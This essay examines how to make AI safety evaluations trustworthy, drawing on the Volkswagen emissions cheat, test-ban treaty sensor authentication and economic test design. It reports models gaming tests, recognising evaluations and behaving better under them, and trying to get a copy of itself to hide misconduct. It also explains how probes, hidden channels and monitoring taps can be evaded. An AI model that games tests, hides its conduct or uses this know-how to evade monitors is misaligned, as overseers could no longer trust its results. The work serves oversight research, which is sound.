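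None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting shortcuts as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with abilities it may not have.

Committing to a rule before the test wouldn't show what the model would have done without the shortcut. The laboratory would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to find that out.

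METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because the model had spoiled the test, METR depended more on OpenAI, the model's operator.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so visible, because if it and OpenAI could catch this, they would probably catch worse conduct too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR thinks a conventional test before release can't determine whether a model's behavior has improved or the model has only become better at hiding misconduct.

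### The Volkswagen software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear case of a system that behaved well only during testing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), engineers turned to cheating software when they realised they couldn't design an engine that would meet the new US limits on nitrogen oxides and still sell.

Official tests took place on rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stood still, and the car followed a published schedule of speeds. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), analysed the software that controlled the engines. The software compared the distance driven and the time since the engine started with the profiles of known tests. When they matched, it kept the pollution controls fully on.

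If regulators had protected those tests with every method described so far, all the evidence would have been genuine and the cars would still have broken the limit on the road. The tests would have followed the committed plan, since the schedule and the limits were fixed long in advance. The engine software would have had the same hash in the tested car and the customer's car. Signed instruments and a chain of custody would have delivered the exact readings. A second laboratory would have repeated the test and got the same result, and attested execution would have proved that the approved software was running.

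Publishing the test schedule in advance helped Volkswagen cheat, because its software had to recognize when a test was under way. Regulators published the schedule so that any laboratory could repeat the test fairly. With a hiding commitment, a laboratory can avoid this conflict by fixing a secret schedule before the test and revealing it afterwards.

Committing each software version to a public log would also have given later investigators dated copies to examine. In 2014 Volkswagen's engineers improved the software's ability to recognise tests, partly by using the angle of the steering wheel, and installed the new version in existing cars. The company told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. Without such a log, Contag and colleagues had to collect old versions from car-tuning enthusiasts and a portal for repair shops.

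Staging weakens a pass as evidence by the same arithmetic as tampering. If a dangerous model recognises the intrusion test and hides its ability 30% of the time, a pass is no stronger evidence than it was at t = 0.3, and more passes add little if the model would recognise every test of this kind. The regulator could lower t by removing the company's control of the logs, but that would not reduce staging.

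### Models that recognise tests

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 openly available models harmful requests wrapped in a role-play designed to get past their safeguards. They then repeated the requests after announcing a formal safety evaluation and describing its theme and possible consequences. DeepSeek-V3 responded safely to 55% of the requests without the announcement and to all of them with it. Mistral Large's rate of safe responses rose from 3% to 78%, while that of a small Qwen model (3 billion parameters) stayed at 5%.

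These differences show that the setting of a test can greatly change its result. They are weaker evidence that models scheme, since an announcement about safety could make a model more cautious, as any warning would. Fan and colleagues say the change may be an accidental product of training, perhaps because the training text describes people who behave differently when somebody is assessing them. Either way, the regulator has a problem, because she wants to know what the model does when nobody has warned it.

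Some models also raised the possibility of a test in the plain condition, which contained no hint of one. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did so in 12% of its answers, but most models did so in 3% or fewer. These are older models, and METR reported in 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. But both models could distinguish test scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one.

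### Test cues as leaked information

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, gives a limit on how much a system's conduct can differ between tests and real use. The limit depends on the cues that reach the system. Let I be the *mutual information* between the setting and everything the system sees, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether this is a test. I is zero if the cues reveal nothing. If B is the worst possible harm from one action, then

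|average harm in tests − average harm in real use| ≤ B × √(2 × I)

The proof starts from the fact that the system can react only to what it sees, so its actions can't depend on the setting more strongly than the cues do. A standard inequality then turns that limit on information into a limit on how much the system's pattern of actions can differ between the two settings.

Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of test prompts and 40% of ordinary ones, and the prompts don't otherwise differ. Then I is about 0.02. If each harmful answer counts as one unit of harm, the share of harmful answers can differ between test and ordinary prompts by at most 20 percentage points. A model reaches that limit if it gives a harmful answer whenever the phrase is missing, and only then, because it answers 40% of test prompts and 60% of ordinary ones harmfully.

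Weak cues add up over a long task. With ten independent cues of this strength, a model that misbehaves when it sees four or fewer of them will misbehave in 17% of tests and 63% of real tasks. An agent that works for hours in a simulated company may see far more than ten.

The formula holds only if the same action counts as equally harmful in both settings, and tests and real use are equally common. If only one interaction in ten is a test, a system that always recognises tests has an I of about 0.33. The formula would then cap the difference at 81 percentage points, although it could be 100. Replacing 2 × I with I / (2p(1 − p)), where p is the share of interactions that are tests, corrects the cap.

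A laboratory can't use the formula to certify a test, because *I* is generally impossible to calculate for long conversations. But the formula supports removing cues, even if the laboratory can't remove them all.

### Surprise and disguise

An unannounced test makes it harder for a company to prepare. If the laboratory buys access under the name of an ordinary customer, the company doesn't know when to switch on an extra filter or serve a weaker model. Withholding notice helps much less when the system can detect a test from its content. Volkswagen's software and QwQ-32B both detected tests without being told about them.

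Disguising the test is more promising. A secret driving schedule would have defeated software that relied on published ones. But Contag and colleagues found that software in the Fiat 500X used a timer to stay in its cleaner mode for about as long as a test usually lasts. Exposing that car would have taken a longer test, so the laboratory should vary the test's length and setting as well as its questions.

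A tester can also vary the cues that reveal a test and compare the results. *Catching defeat devices*, from the research organisation the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), sets out a seven-step version of this approach for cars, demonstrated on two Mercedes models. An AI laboratory could give a model the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once with as many of those signs removed as possible. A large difference in results would be strong evidence that the cues matter. Equal results would be weaker evidence of honesty, since the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

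Telling a model that it isn't in a test has mixed effects. Fan and colleagues gave Mistral Large a memory that contained its five most recent test exchanges, and it responded safely to 92% of the harmful requests. When they added a false statement that no test was taking place, the share of answers that mentioned a test fell from 97% to 6%, but the model still responded safely to 72% of the requests. A laboratory that looked only at what the model wrote would have concluded that the false statement worked almost perfectly. The old exchanges may have made the model cautious even if it didn't suspect a test, or it may have still suspected one without writing so.

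The best way to disguise a test may be to copy real work closely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* placed four models in a simulated AI company as coding assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models couldn't reliably tell the test transcripts from real ones, which makes the finding of no confirmed sabotage more valuable. Many tests of dangerous abilities are harder to disguise. Some hacking tests plant secret strings for the model to collect, which real corporate networks don't contain, and a laboratory can't let a model attack a real hospital to make a test convincing.

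### Looking inside the system

Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched engine software for comparisons with known driving schedules. It found a possible defeat device in 406 of 926 software versions, without anyone driving a car. But it looked for only one technique and would have missed the timer in the Fiat.

A neural network has no readable line of code that checks for a test, so researchers can train a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and tries to predict whether the model is in a test or in real use. Santos-Grueiro recommends such audits. An accurate probe shows that this information is present in the model, even if the model's behavior looks perfect, but it doesn't show that the model acts on the information.

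Santos-Grueiro also tried to train two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, so that a probe could no longer detect certain cues. The models had first been trained to show unwanted behaviors in response to those cues, such as agreeing with a user who believed in a flat Earth, or writing insecure code if the prompt mentioned a certain year. The training against the probe was then gradually strengthened. The probe stopped detecting the flat-Earth cue about halfway through this increase, but the Qwen model kept agreeing with the user until the training was near full strength. An auditor relying on the probe at the halfway point would have cleared a model that still had the unwanted behavior.

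The other results were also uneven. The training had no effect on the Qwen model's insecure code. In the Llama model, it removed bad habits at medium strength, but they returned at higher strength. The cues were also artificial and didn't mark real tests, so the experiments give little evidence of how well the method would work on a model that had learned to recognise tests by itself. For now, probes seem useful for raising suspicion but much too weak to rule out a problem.

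Written reasoning is easier to inspect. METR thinks OpenAI was right not to train the model against its reasoning, since such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. In 72% of the episodes in which models exploited a test, Thaman found an explicit rationale in the reasoning. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%, as well as most of Claude Opus 4.7's cheating in AISI's tests.

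### Evidence from real use

Volkswagen's cheating was discovered because researchers measured cars' emissions on the road. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars with portable instruments. One of them travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, two of the three also went through laboratory tests, which allowed a direct comparison with the road results. If the software turned down the pollution controls on the road, the instruments recorded the resulting pollution.

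The comparison raised suspicion but did not reveal the cause. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees blamed innocent technical problems in the data and presentations they gave regulators. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (2015), from California's air regulator, CARB, says that the company admitted the truth only after EPA and CARB demanded an explanation. Volkswagen's later settlement with the US government required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable instruments.

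A regulator could make a similar comparison for an AI model. Suppose the model refuses 98% of 500 harmful requests in a test and 90% of 500 harmful requests from real customers. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The company could reply, perhaps correctly, that customers ask different questions. The regulator could then have the laboratory repeat the customers' requests in its test. If the model refused nearly all of them there, the company's explanation would be much less plausible.

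Observing real use is better for learning what a model tends to do than for learning the worst it could do. Most customers never ask for help with an intrusion, but the regulator wants to know whether the model can provide it before a criminal finds out. Also, if a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an inspector must read about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and those conversations contain customers' private information.

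The larger problem with evidence from real use is that the company again controls the record. The West Virginia researchers could attach their own instruments to an exhaust pipe, but an AI company decides what to keep in its logs. If it can delete the worst conversations before the regulator samples them, she has avoided staged behavior but not tampering. She would need a recorder on the company's premises that copies or hashes each reply before the company can edit it, and a way to verify that the recorder captures all the traffic.

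## Treaty monitoring with sensors on the inspected party's territory

Arms-control engineers have long worked on a similar recorder. A country that agrees to stop testing nuclear weapons may have to accept a rival's seismometer on its own soil. The rival, or *monitor*, needs to trust the readings even though the *host* country controls the ground around the instrument and the line that carries the data out. The host needs to be sure that the instrument transmits only measurements of ground movement. In AI testing, the host corresponds to the operator and the monitor to the relying party.

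Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on this problem. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia described the finished scheme in 1988 in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He assumed that the host and the monitor were both deceitful.

### From encryption to joined channels

The obvious way to keep the host from forging sensor data is to put a secret key in the sensor and encrypt everything it sends. In Simmons's example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), each message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros. The monitor decrypts it and accepts it only if the zeros are there. A message forged without the key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being accepted. This protects the monitor from forgeries, but the host sees only scrambled data and can't tell whether they describe an earthquake or the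 traffic at a nearby air base.

The host could ask for the key so that it can read the sensor data. In ordinary encryption, however, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so the host could also use it to send a forged reading that hides a nuclear test. One compromise is to give the host each key just after its last use, but then the host can read the data only after it has left the country. The monitor also has the key from the start, so it could forge a record of an explosion. If the host dismissed a real record as forged, a neutral country couldn't tell which of them was lying.

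Public-key cryptography partly solves this problem. The sensor encrypts with a secret key, and the host receives a different key that only decrypts. The host can read each message before letting it out but can't forge one. If the monitor built the sensor, though, it may have kept a copy of the secret key, so the neutral country still has reason to doubt the messages.

Simmons's last step was to join two or more authentication channels, so that each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. Suppose a unit built by the monitor signs each reading, a unit built by the host signs the signed reading, and a unit from a neutral country signs the result. A reading counts only if all three signatures are valid, so the monitor can't forge evidence of an explosion, and the host can't forge readings that hide one, without the other parties' keys.

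Simmons claimed four properties for the joined scheme:

- No part of the data has to stay secret from any participant at any time.
- No party, and no group smaller than all the parties together, can produce an undetectable forgery.
- No party can weaken the others' confidence in the data by acting alone.
- Third parties, such as arbiters, have logical grounds for accepting the data as authentic.

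The third property covers the case where a host publishes its own key after a violation and claims that anyone could have forged the reading. The host's signature would then be worthless, but the other two signatures would still be valid. A regulator defending a decision in court would want the fourth property as much as an arms inspector does.

Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor system itself works. The only deceptions he considered were forging, altering or resending its data.

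### Hidden messages inside valid signatures

Even if the host can read every message, the signature may carry a second, hidden message. In the late 1970s, the US considered shuttling 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know which silos to attack. Soviet sensors would report whether each silo held a missile, without revealing which silo it was. Ten bits hidden in each report's signature would have been enough to identify the silo.

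Simmons showed how to hide such a message using the El Gamal signature scheme. The signer has a permanent secret number, say 7, and picks a fresh random number r for each reading. In a toy version, the signature on a reading m has two parts. The first, x, is the remainder when 5ʳ is divided by 23. The second, y, is chosen so that 7x + ry and m leave the same remainder when divided by 22. For a reading of 10 and r = 9, x is 11 and y is 17. Anyone can verify this signature using public numbers. But a monitor who knows the secret 7 can work out that r was 9, so the signer can use r to carry a message instead of picking it at random. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one, and the host can't detect it without breaking the scheme.

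Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, proposed making the host an *active warden* that relays the sensor's messages and mixes its own random numbers into the proof of authenticity. This destroys any hidden message, but the monitor can still confirm the source and the host still can't forge anything. The sensor can signal one bit by sending something invalid and forcing the host to stop, but the host will notice. In the more practical version, the proof expires once the monitor has checked it, so it can't be used to persuade a treaty arbiter later. Desmedt's version with lasting signatures is harder to use. Neither version removes signals hidden in the timing or physical form of the transmission, which need separate treatment.

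### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 led to a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. By 30 June 2025, 301 of its 321 planned stations were in place, according to the treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2025). The treaty is not yet in force, and CTBTO (2026) still listed bringing it into force as a central priority.

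Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. More than 180 countries have signed the treaty. With a shared key, any country that could check the data could also forge them.

*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) describes the safeguards at the treaty's monitoring stations. A tamper-resistant device at each station holds the private key and reports any attempt to interfere with it. In the newer data format, the station signs the data from each sensor, then signs and numbers the whole packet. Seismic stations also report whether the lid of the vault or borehole is open. Stations that transmit continuously must deliver at least 98% of the expected data, so a host can't drop an hour of unfavorable data unnoticed.

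The data centre doesn't use data with invalid signatures to detect events, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). A host country could therefore keep its own station's data from being used by corrupting the signatures, though the failures would be easy to notice.

Anyone who could register a false public key for a station could sign any data in its name. The network therefore also needs a trustworthy way to generate and distribute keys, as Craft argued in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*. This work is continuing, and in April 2026 the organisation held a three-day course on generating keys and installing certificates, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

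Overlapping stations provide a second protection, because analysts compare each station's signals with the rest of the network. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise. In *Putting the CTBT into practice*, Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) expected several stations, usually in different countries, to detect most events of interest.

Suppose four stations each have an independent 10% chance of missing a small explosion, and the host has a 30% chance of falsifying data from the one station on its territory to hide the explosion. That station then shows no explosion 37% of the time, and the probability that all four show none is 0.37 × 0.1³, or about 1 in 2,700. If all four were on the host's territory and one act of tampering falsified the data from all of them, the probability would be about 30%.

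Even when the data are authentic, someone still has to judge whether a country broke the treaty. The organisation collects and analyses the data but leaves that judgement to the member states. An on-site inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council.

### Authenticating the equipment

Signatures can't show that a sensor measures what it should. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) described sensors in sealed enclosures that destroy the private signing key when they detect tampering. If someone propped a photograph in front of a camera in such an enclosure, the camera would still produce a validly signed image.

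It would help if the monitor inspected the equipment, but the host also has to inspect it to be sure it won't leak secrets. Each side wants to be the last to handle it, since the other could alter it afterwards. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, suggest that the two sides design the equipment together. The host then checks several identical copies. The monitor picks one at random for the measurement and another to take home and, if it likes, take apart. The copy used in the measurement may have recorded secrets, but it never has to leave the host country.

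Suppose the host presents ten copies and has doctored five. The chance that the monitor uses a doctored copy and takes home a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or 28%. But the monitor has a 50% chance of taking home a doctored copy, and can then discover the fraud. If the host doctors only one copy, both chances fall to 10%.

These odds assume that nobody swaps the copies after the monitor has chosen. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues warn of this risk in *Defining the Questions*, drawing on research into stage magic. People often miss a substitution when they are distracted, for example by a fire alarm or a birthday cake. A host can also steer the choice by making some copies easier to reach and giving the inspectors little time. The paper recommends sealing each copy as soon as the monitor selects it. It also points out that confidence in the whole system is the product of confidence in each part,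 so a system that needs five safeguards to hold is only 59% reliable if each safeguard is 90% reliable.

Researchers are still working on how to authenticate equipment. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists work from January 2026 on finding tampered radiation detectors by feeding varied inputs to several detectors and comparing their responses.

### A design for AI data centres

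The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has applied this approach to computing. In its 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya imagines an agreement between rivals such as the US and China. The agreement might allow each side to deploy only approved AI systems, perhaps those that have passed a standard set of safety tests. Cankaya assumes that the host's government and companies may all be colluding to cheat, and that the monitor's may be colluding to steal the host's models.

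The design separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Network taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world hash all the traffic and send the monitor only the hashes, while the host stores the traffic itself. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the host the same signal that the monitor receives, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. The host's own equipment also acts as a hardware version of Desmedt's active warden, receiving and re-sending the signal to remove messages hidden in its timing or light. A second splitter lets the monitor check that the host passed everything on unchanged.

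Perhaps years later, the monitor chooses some of the hashes at random. The host has to feed the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers form at least three clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the computation broke the rules. A verdict is released only if the clusters agree. If the host can't produce matching traffic, it fails the check. If a repeated computation gives a different result, or the clusters disagree, an investigation follows.

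Because the taps don't interpret the traffic, they can be simple devices without software, which are hard to attack. The complicated analysis happens elsewhere, and the monitor sees only the verdict. The monitor can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat has to evade future detection methods as well as current ones.

As in Simmons's scheme, neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya thinks it borderline impossible to make a processor that two rival states would both trust, and mentions malicious circuits that researchers created by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This rules out relying on enclaves alone. The design also avoids the need for a jointly trusted data centre, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned could take years of collaboration. Both sides can inspect the parts they must trust, such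 as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures. Guards, cameras and inspections are still essential, because data could travel unmonitored over a cable that bypassed the taps. Like the highest audit level proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the design is meant to catch a determined deceiver.

### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a schematic design for the gateway that would hash the traffic and remove hidden signals. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts. Other parts of the system are further along:

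| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | Commercial taps; Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record its exchange traffic in Frankfurt | Taps that can withstand a hostile state |
| Removing hidden signals | A reprogrammed network switch from Rice University | A version wired into a chip without software |
| Gateway with mutual checks | A schematic design and a rough cost estimate | A demonstration device |
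| Repeating a computation exactly | A proof of concept with a 4-billion-parameter model | A faster version |
| Isolated evaluation | Similar systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version that can handle AI workloads |

No working system exists yet, so nobody knows how often one would raise false alarms. A mismatched hash could mean cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If the monitor treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it excuses them all, the host can cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya says the two sides need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, but doesn't yet offer one.

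Sampling also leaves room for small violations. In one of Cankaya's examples, a host handles 17 billion requests a day and proves about 11,000 of them, chosen at random. If all the proofs succeed, the monitor can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still mean nearly five million violations a day. Sampling at this rate may be enough to detect a large secret project, but a single forbidden answer about a pathogen could do great harm.

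### Where the comparison with test-ban monitoring fails

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so neighbours' stations can still detect it if the host falsifies data from its own. There is no comparable way to detect from abroad what a model has computed. The three clusters in Cankaya's design protect against a faulty or compromised computer, but they all receive their evidence from the same taps. If the host bypasses the taps, all three clusters will fail to detect the violation.

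The host could also copy a model and run it in a building the monitor doesn't know about. At one byte per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues does not cover undeclared computers, whereas the test-ban network covers the whole planet.

The taps would make it hard to smuggle a model out over the network. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit hidden channels to less than a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending 400 gigabytes would take about a century. But a page of text would take less than half a minute, so the host could still send out short forbidden answers.

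Secrecy also makes AI harder to monitor. Simmons could let every participant read all the data because sharing seismic readings does no harm. An AI data centre's traffic contains customers' conversations and trade secrets, so the monitor has to accept a verdict on material it can't see. Nuclear warhead inspectors face the same problem, and Cankaya cites devices that show them only whether a warhead passed.

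The test-ban treaty prohibits one kind of event, whose physical effects are well understood, while rules about AI may depend on the meaning of what a model writes. Cankaya proposes using AI inspectors to judge that meaning, but text in the records could manipulate them. A company can also retrain a model the day after its safety test.

Unlike the host of a seismometer, who doesn't control earthquakes, the operator of a data centre chooses what its computers run. In the intrusion test, taps and a later rerun could confirm that the declared model had produced the transcripts. They wouldn't reveal misleading instructions or too short a time limit unless the agreed rules covered those choices and the clusters checked them.

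Unlike an explosion, a computation can be repeated, which gives AI monitors an advantage. If the host has kept the inputs and settings, the monitor can check an answer years later. But if the model recognised the test and hid its abilities, an exact rerun will reproduce the misleading answer.

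## Designing tests when some falsification cannot be prevented

A company willing to spend enough can beat any of the safeguards described so far. Economists who study testing ask which test a regulator should choose when she knows that companies can fake their results. The answer depends on how much faking costs and how likely she is to notice it.

### Two meanings of commitment

In cryptography, a commitment fixes a message so that others can detect a later change. Economists say a tester commits when it binds itself in advance to a rule that turns observations into signals or decisions, and follows that rule even when it would rather not. The tester does this to influence what companies do before the test. A laboratory could hash a strict rule and prove a year later that the rule never changed, but the rule would not have affected the behavior of companies that had never heard of it.

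Economists usually assume that the tester announces its rule publicly, which can reveal secrets. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) retell how the poet Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for his work. Goethe left a secret minimum price with his lawyer, who leaked it, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. Canetti and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to remove the need for a trusted third party. The tester fixes a hidden rule, proves that participants do best by answering truthfully, and later proves that the outcome followed from the rule, all without revealing the rule. The method also works for rules that include a lottery.

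### A test that companies can fake

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a company that can secretly change what goes into a test, as Volkswagen did. In their model, each product has a true *state*, a number s. The regulator gains s if she approves the product and nothing if she rejects it, so she wants to approve *compliant* products, those with s of zero or above, and reject the rest. The company gains 1 from any approval. It can make a product in state s look like one in state t, at a cost that rises with the distance between them. The company knows the test and falsifies whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost.

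Suppose that each AI system has a state between −1 and 1, that approval is worth 1, and that faking a different state costs half the distance between the real state and the faked one. Making a system at −0.2 look like one at 0.3 then costs 0.25, a quarter of the value of approval. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are noncompliant, with states spread evenly between −1 and 0, and 800 are compliant, with states spread evenly between 0 and 1.

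The obvious test, which approves every score of zero or more, is useless here because all 1,000 systems pass. Even the worst system loses only 0.5 by falsifying its score up to zero, and it gains 1 from approval. Raising the pass mark to 1 doesn't help by itself, because a system at −0.2 would lose 0.6 by falsifying its score, still less than the 1 it gains from approval.

The optimal test puts the standard at 1 but also gives lower scores some chance of approval, just enough to remove the gain from faking. If the system at −0.2 fakes a score of 1, its company keeps 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 after costs. The regulator must therefore approve an honest −0.2 with probability 0.4. The same reasoning gives every score s an approval probability of

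1 − 0.5 × (1 − s)

This is 0.05 for a score of −0.9 and almost 0.5 for a score just below zero. On average, a quarter of the 200 noncompliant systems, or 50, receive approval.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's theorem has three cost regions, and the figure of 0.4 is right in only one of them. Costs are high if faking from zero to the top score costs at least 1. Here it costs 0.5, so the example falls in one of the other two regions, depending on the average state. The average is 0.3, which is not negative, so costs are intermediate and the regulator can approve the top score with certainty.

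If the average state were negative, the same faking cost would put the example in the low-cost region, where even the top score doesn't guarantee approval. Suppose 800 of the systems are noncompliant and 200 compliant, again spread evenly. The systems at −0.5 or above have an average state of zero. By the theorem, the top approval probability equals the cost of faking from −0.5 to 1, which is 0.75. A system at −0.2 now has a 0.15 chance of approval (0.75 − 0.6), and systems below −0.5 have none. The regulator also rejects a quarter of the compliant systems at random.

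### Why compliant companies fake

In the original example, an honest company with a system at 0.2 has a 60% chance of approval. It could instead spend 0.4 on faking a score of 1, which guarantees approval. Its expected payoff is 0.6 either way, and every company in the example faces a similar tie. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that tied companies do what the regulator prefers, so compliant companies fake and noncompliant ones don't. All 800 compliant systems then win approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification* and prove that every optimal test involves it.

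The regulator can break the ties herself by adjusting the odds. Lowering the odds for compliant scores below 1 will make compliant companies strictly prefer to fake, and slightly raising the odds for noncompliant scores will make noncompliant companies strictly prefer honesty.

"Faking" is sometimes less serious than it sounds, because the theoretical model also counts teaching to the test. A company with a safe AI system might spend money tuning it to the laboratory's style of question, which raises the score without making the system safer. But the theoretical model also counts doctoring logs, and a regulator would be unwise to design a test that requires good companies to do that. Their staff would learn how, and the regulator could no longer treat an altered log as a warning sign.

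The regulator can insist on a test that nobody gains by faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, note that such tests spare companies the expense of faking. In the example, the best such test approves every system that scores 0.5 or more. Below 0.5, it reduces the chance of approval by half the shortfall. It approves 750 of the 800 compliant systems and 100 of the 200 noncompliant ones. The regulator therefore approves 50 fewer compliant systems and 50 more noncompliant ones than she could without this requirement.

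### Raising the cost of faking

Integrity measures rarely make falsification impossible, but in the model they raise its cost. A company has to get access to the testing machine to falsify a log that the machine hashes as it writes, and has to break a chip or bribe a guard to falsify a test in an outside enclave. The table shows the optimal test's results at different falsification costs for the population with 200 noncompliant systems. All 800 compliant systems receive approval in every row.

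| Cost of faking, per unit of distance | Noncompliant systems approved, out of 200 | Average spending on faking by compliant companies (approval is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

A modest increase in the cost, from 0.5 to 0.6, cuts noncompliant approvals almost in half. At a cost of 1, the regulator gets every decision right and no longer needs a lottery, because no noncompliant company can profitably reach the standard.

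Compliant companies spend the most when the cost of faking is 1. At higher costs, the regulator can lower the standard, and fewer of them have to fake to reach it. When the cost is 2, for example, the standard can fall to 0.5. Companies may therefore oppose a moderate tightening of the rules even if they would be better off under a much stricter regime.

All these costs are relative to the value of approval. If a new model is worth twice as much to its company as the last one, a cost of 0.5 falls to 0.25 under the same safeguards, and the best available test lets through 125 noncompliant systems instead of 50.

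The advice to set the standard above the real requirement also holds for products that must meet two requirements. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that, when applicants can manipulate their results, every workable scheme uses tests stricter than the real requirements. Giving the two tests in a fixed order also works better than giving them together.

### Free faking and the value of detection

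If companies can fake scores without effort or penalty and the regulator can't detect it, she learns nothing from any test. Every company would produce whichever score was most likely to be approved, so all scores must have the same chance of approval. She therefore approves everything if the average state is positive and rejects everything if it is negative. A results file that the company can edit without leaving a trace comes close to this case.

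Detection can make a test useful even when faking is free. In a second version of their model, Perez-Richet and Skreta let the regulator learn how much a company fakes, though not which of its results are false. Suppose a company has 300 compliant systems, each worth 1 to the regulator, and 600 noncompliant ones, each worth −1. The test has three possible results:

| | Clear pass | Doubtful pass | Fail |
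|---|---|---|---|
| 300 compliant systems | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 600 noncompliant systems | 0 | 100 | 500 |

Half of the doubtful passes are compliant, so the regulator just breaks even by approving them. If she approves them, the honest company gets 400 approvals.

Now suppose the company makes 300 of its noncompliant systems look compliant. Of these, 200 get a clear pass and 100 a doubtful one. The doubtful group now contains 100 compliant systems and 150 noncompliant ones. The regulator knows how much the company has faked, so she rejects the whole group. She still breaks even on the clear passes, which are now half compliant, and approves all 400. The company has gained nothing. If it fakes fewer results, it gets fewer than 400 approvals. If it fakes more, fewer than half of the clear passes are compliant, and the regulator rejects them too.

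Perez-Richet and Skreta call this loss of value a *devaluation*. The company does best by staying honest, and the regulator gets two thirds of what she would gain from perfect information. Without the doubtful grade, the test would have only two possible results and she would gain nothing. With two types of product, as here, the optimal test uses a continuous range of grades and always gives her at least half the value of perfect information.

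Random remeasurement, as in Gujarat, is a practical way to estimate how much an auditor or company fakes. The estimate is imperfect, whereas the theorem assumes perfect detection. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect devaluation to work with imperfect detection too, but they don't model it.

In the model, a regulator would do even better, and get every decision right, if she could commit to rejecting everything from a company that fakes anything. In AI testing, though, rounding differences can make an honest record fail to match, so this rule would sometimes reject everything from an honest company. Gradual devaluation would penalize that company less.

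### When a small loss of credibility destroys a report

So far the regulator has designed the test, but in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) the interested party designs it. In the paper's example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The leader commissions a report on the economy from the central bank and announces the method the bank is supposed to use. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, a small one if it is between 25% and 75% sure, and none if it is less sure. The bank follows the announced method with a probability called its *credibility*. Otherwise the leader secretly chooses the report's contents.

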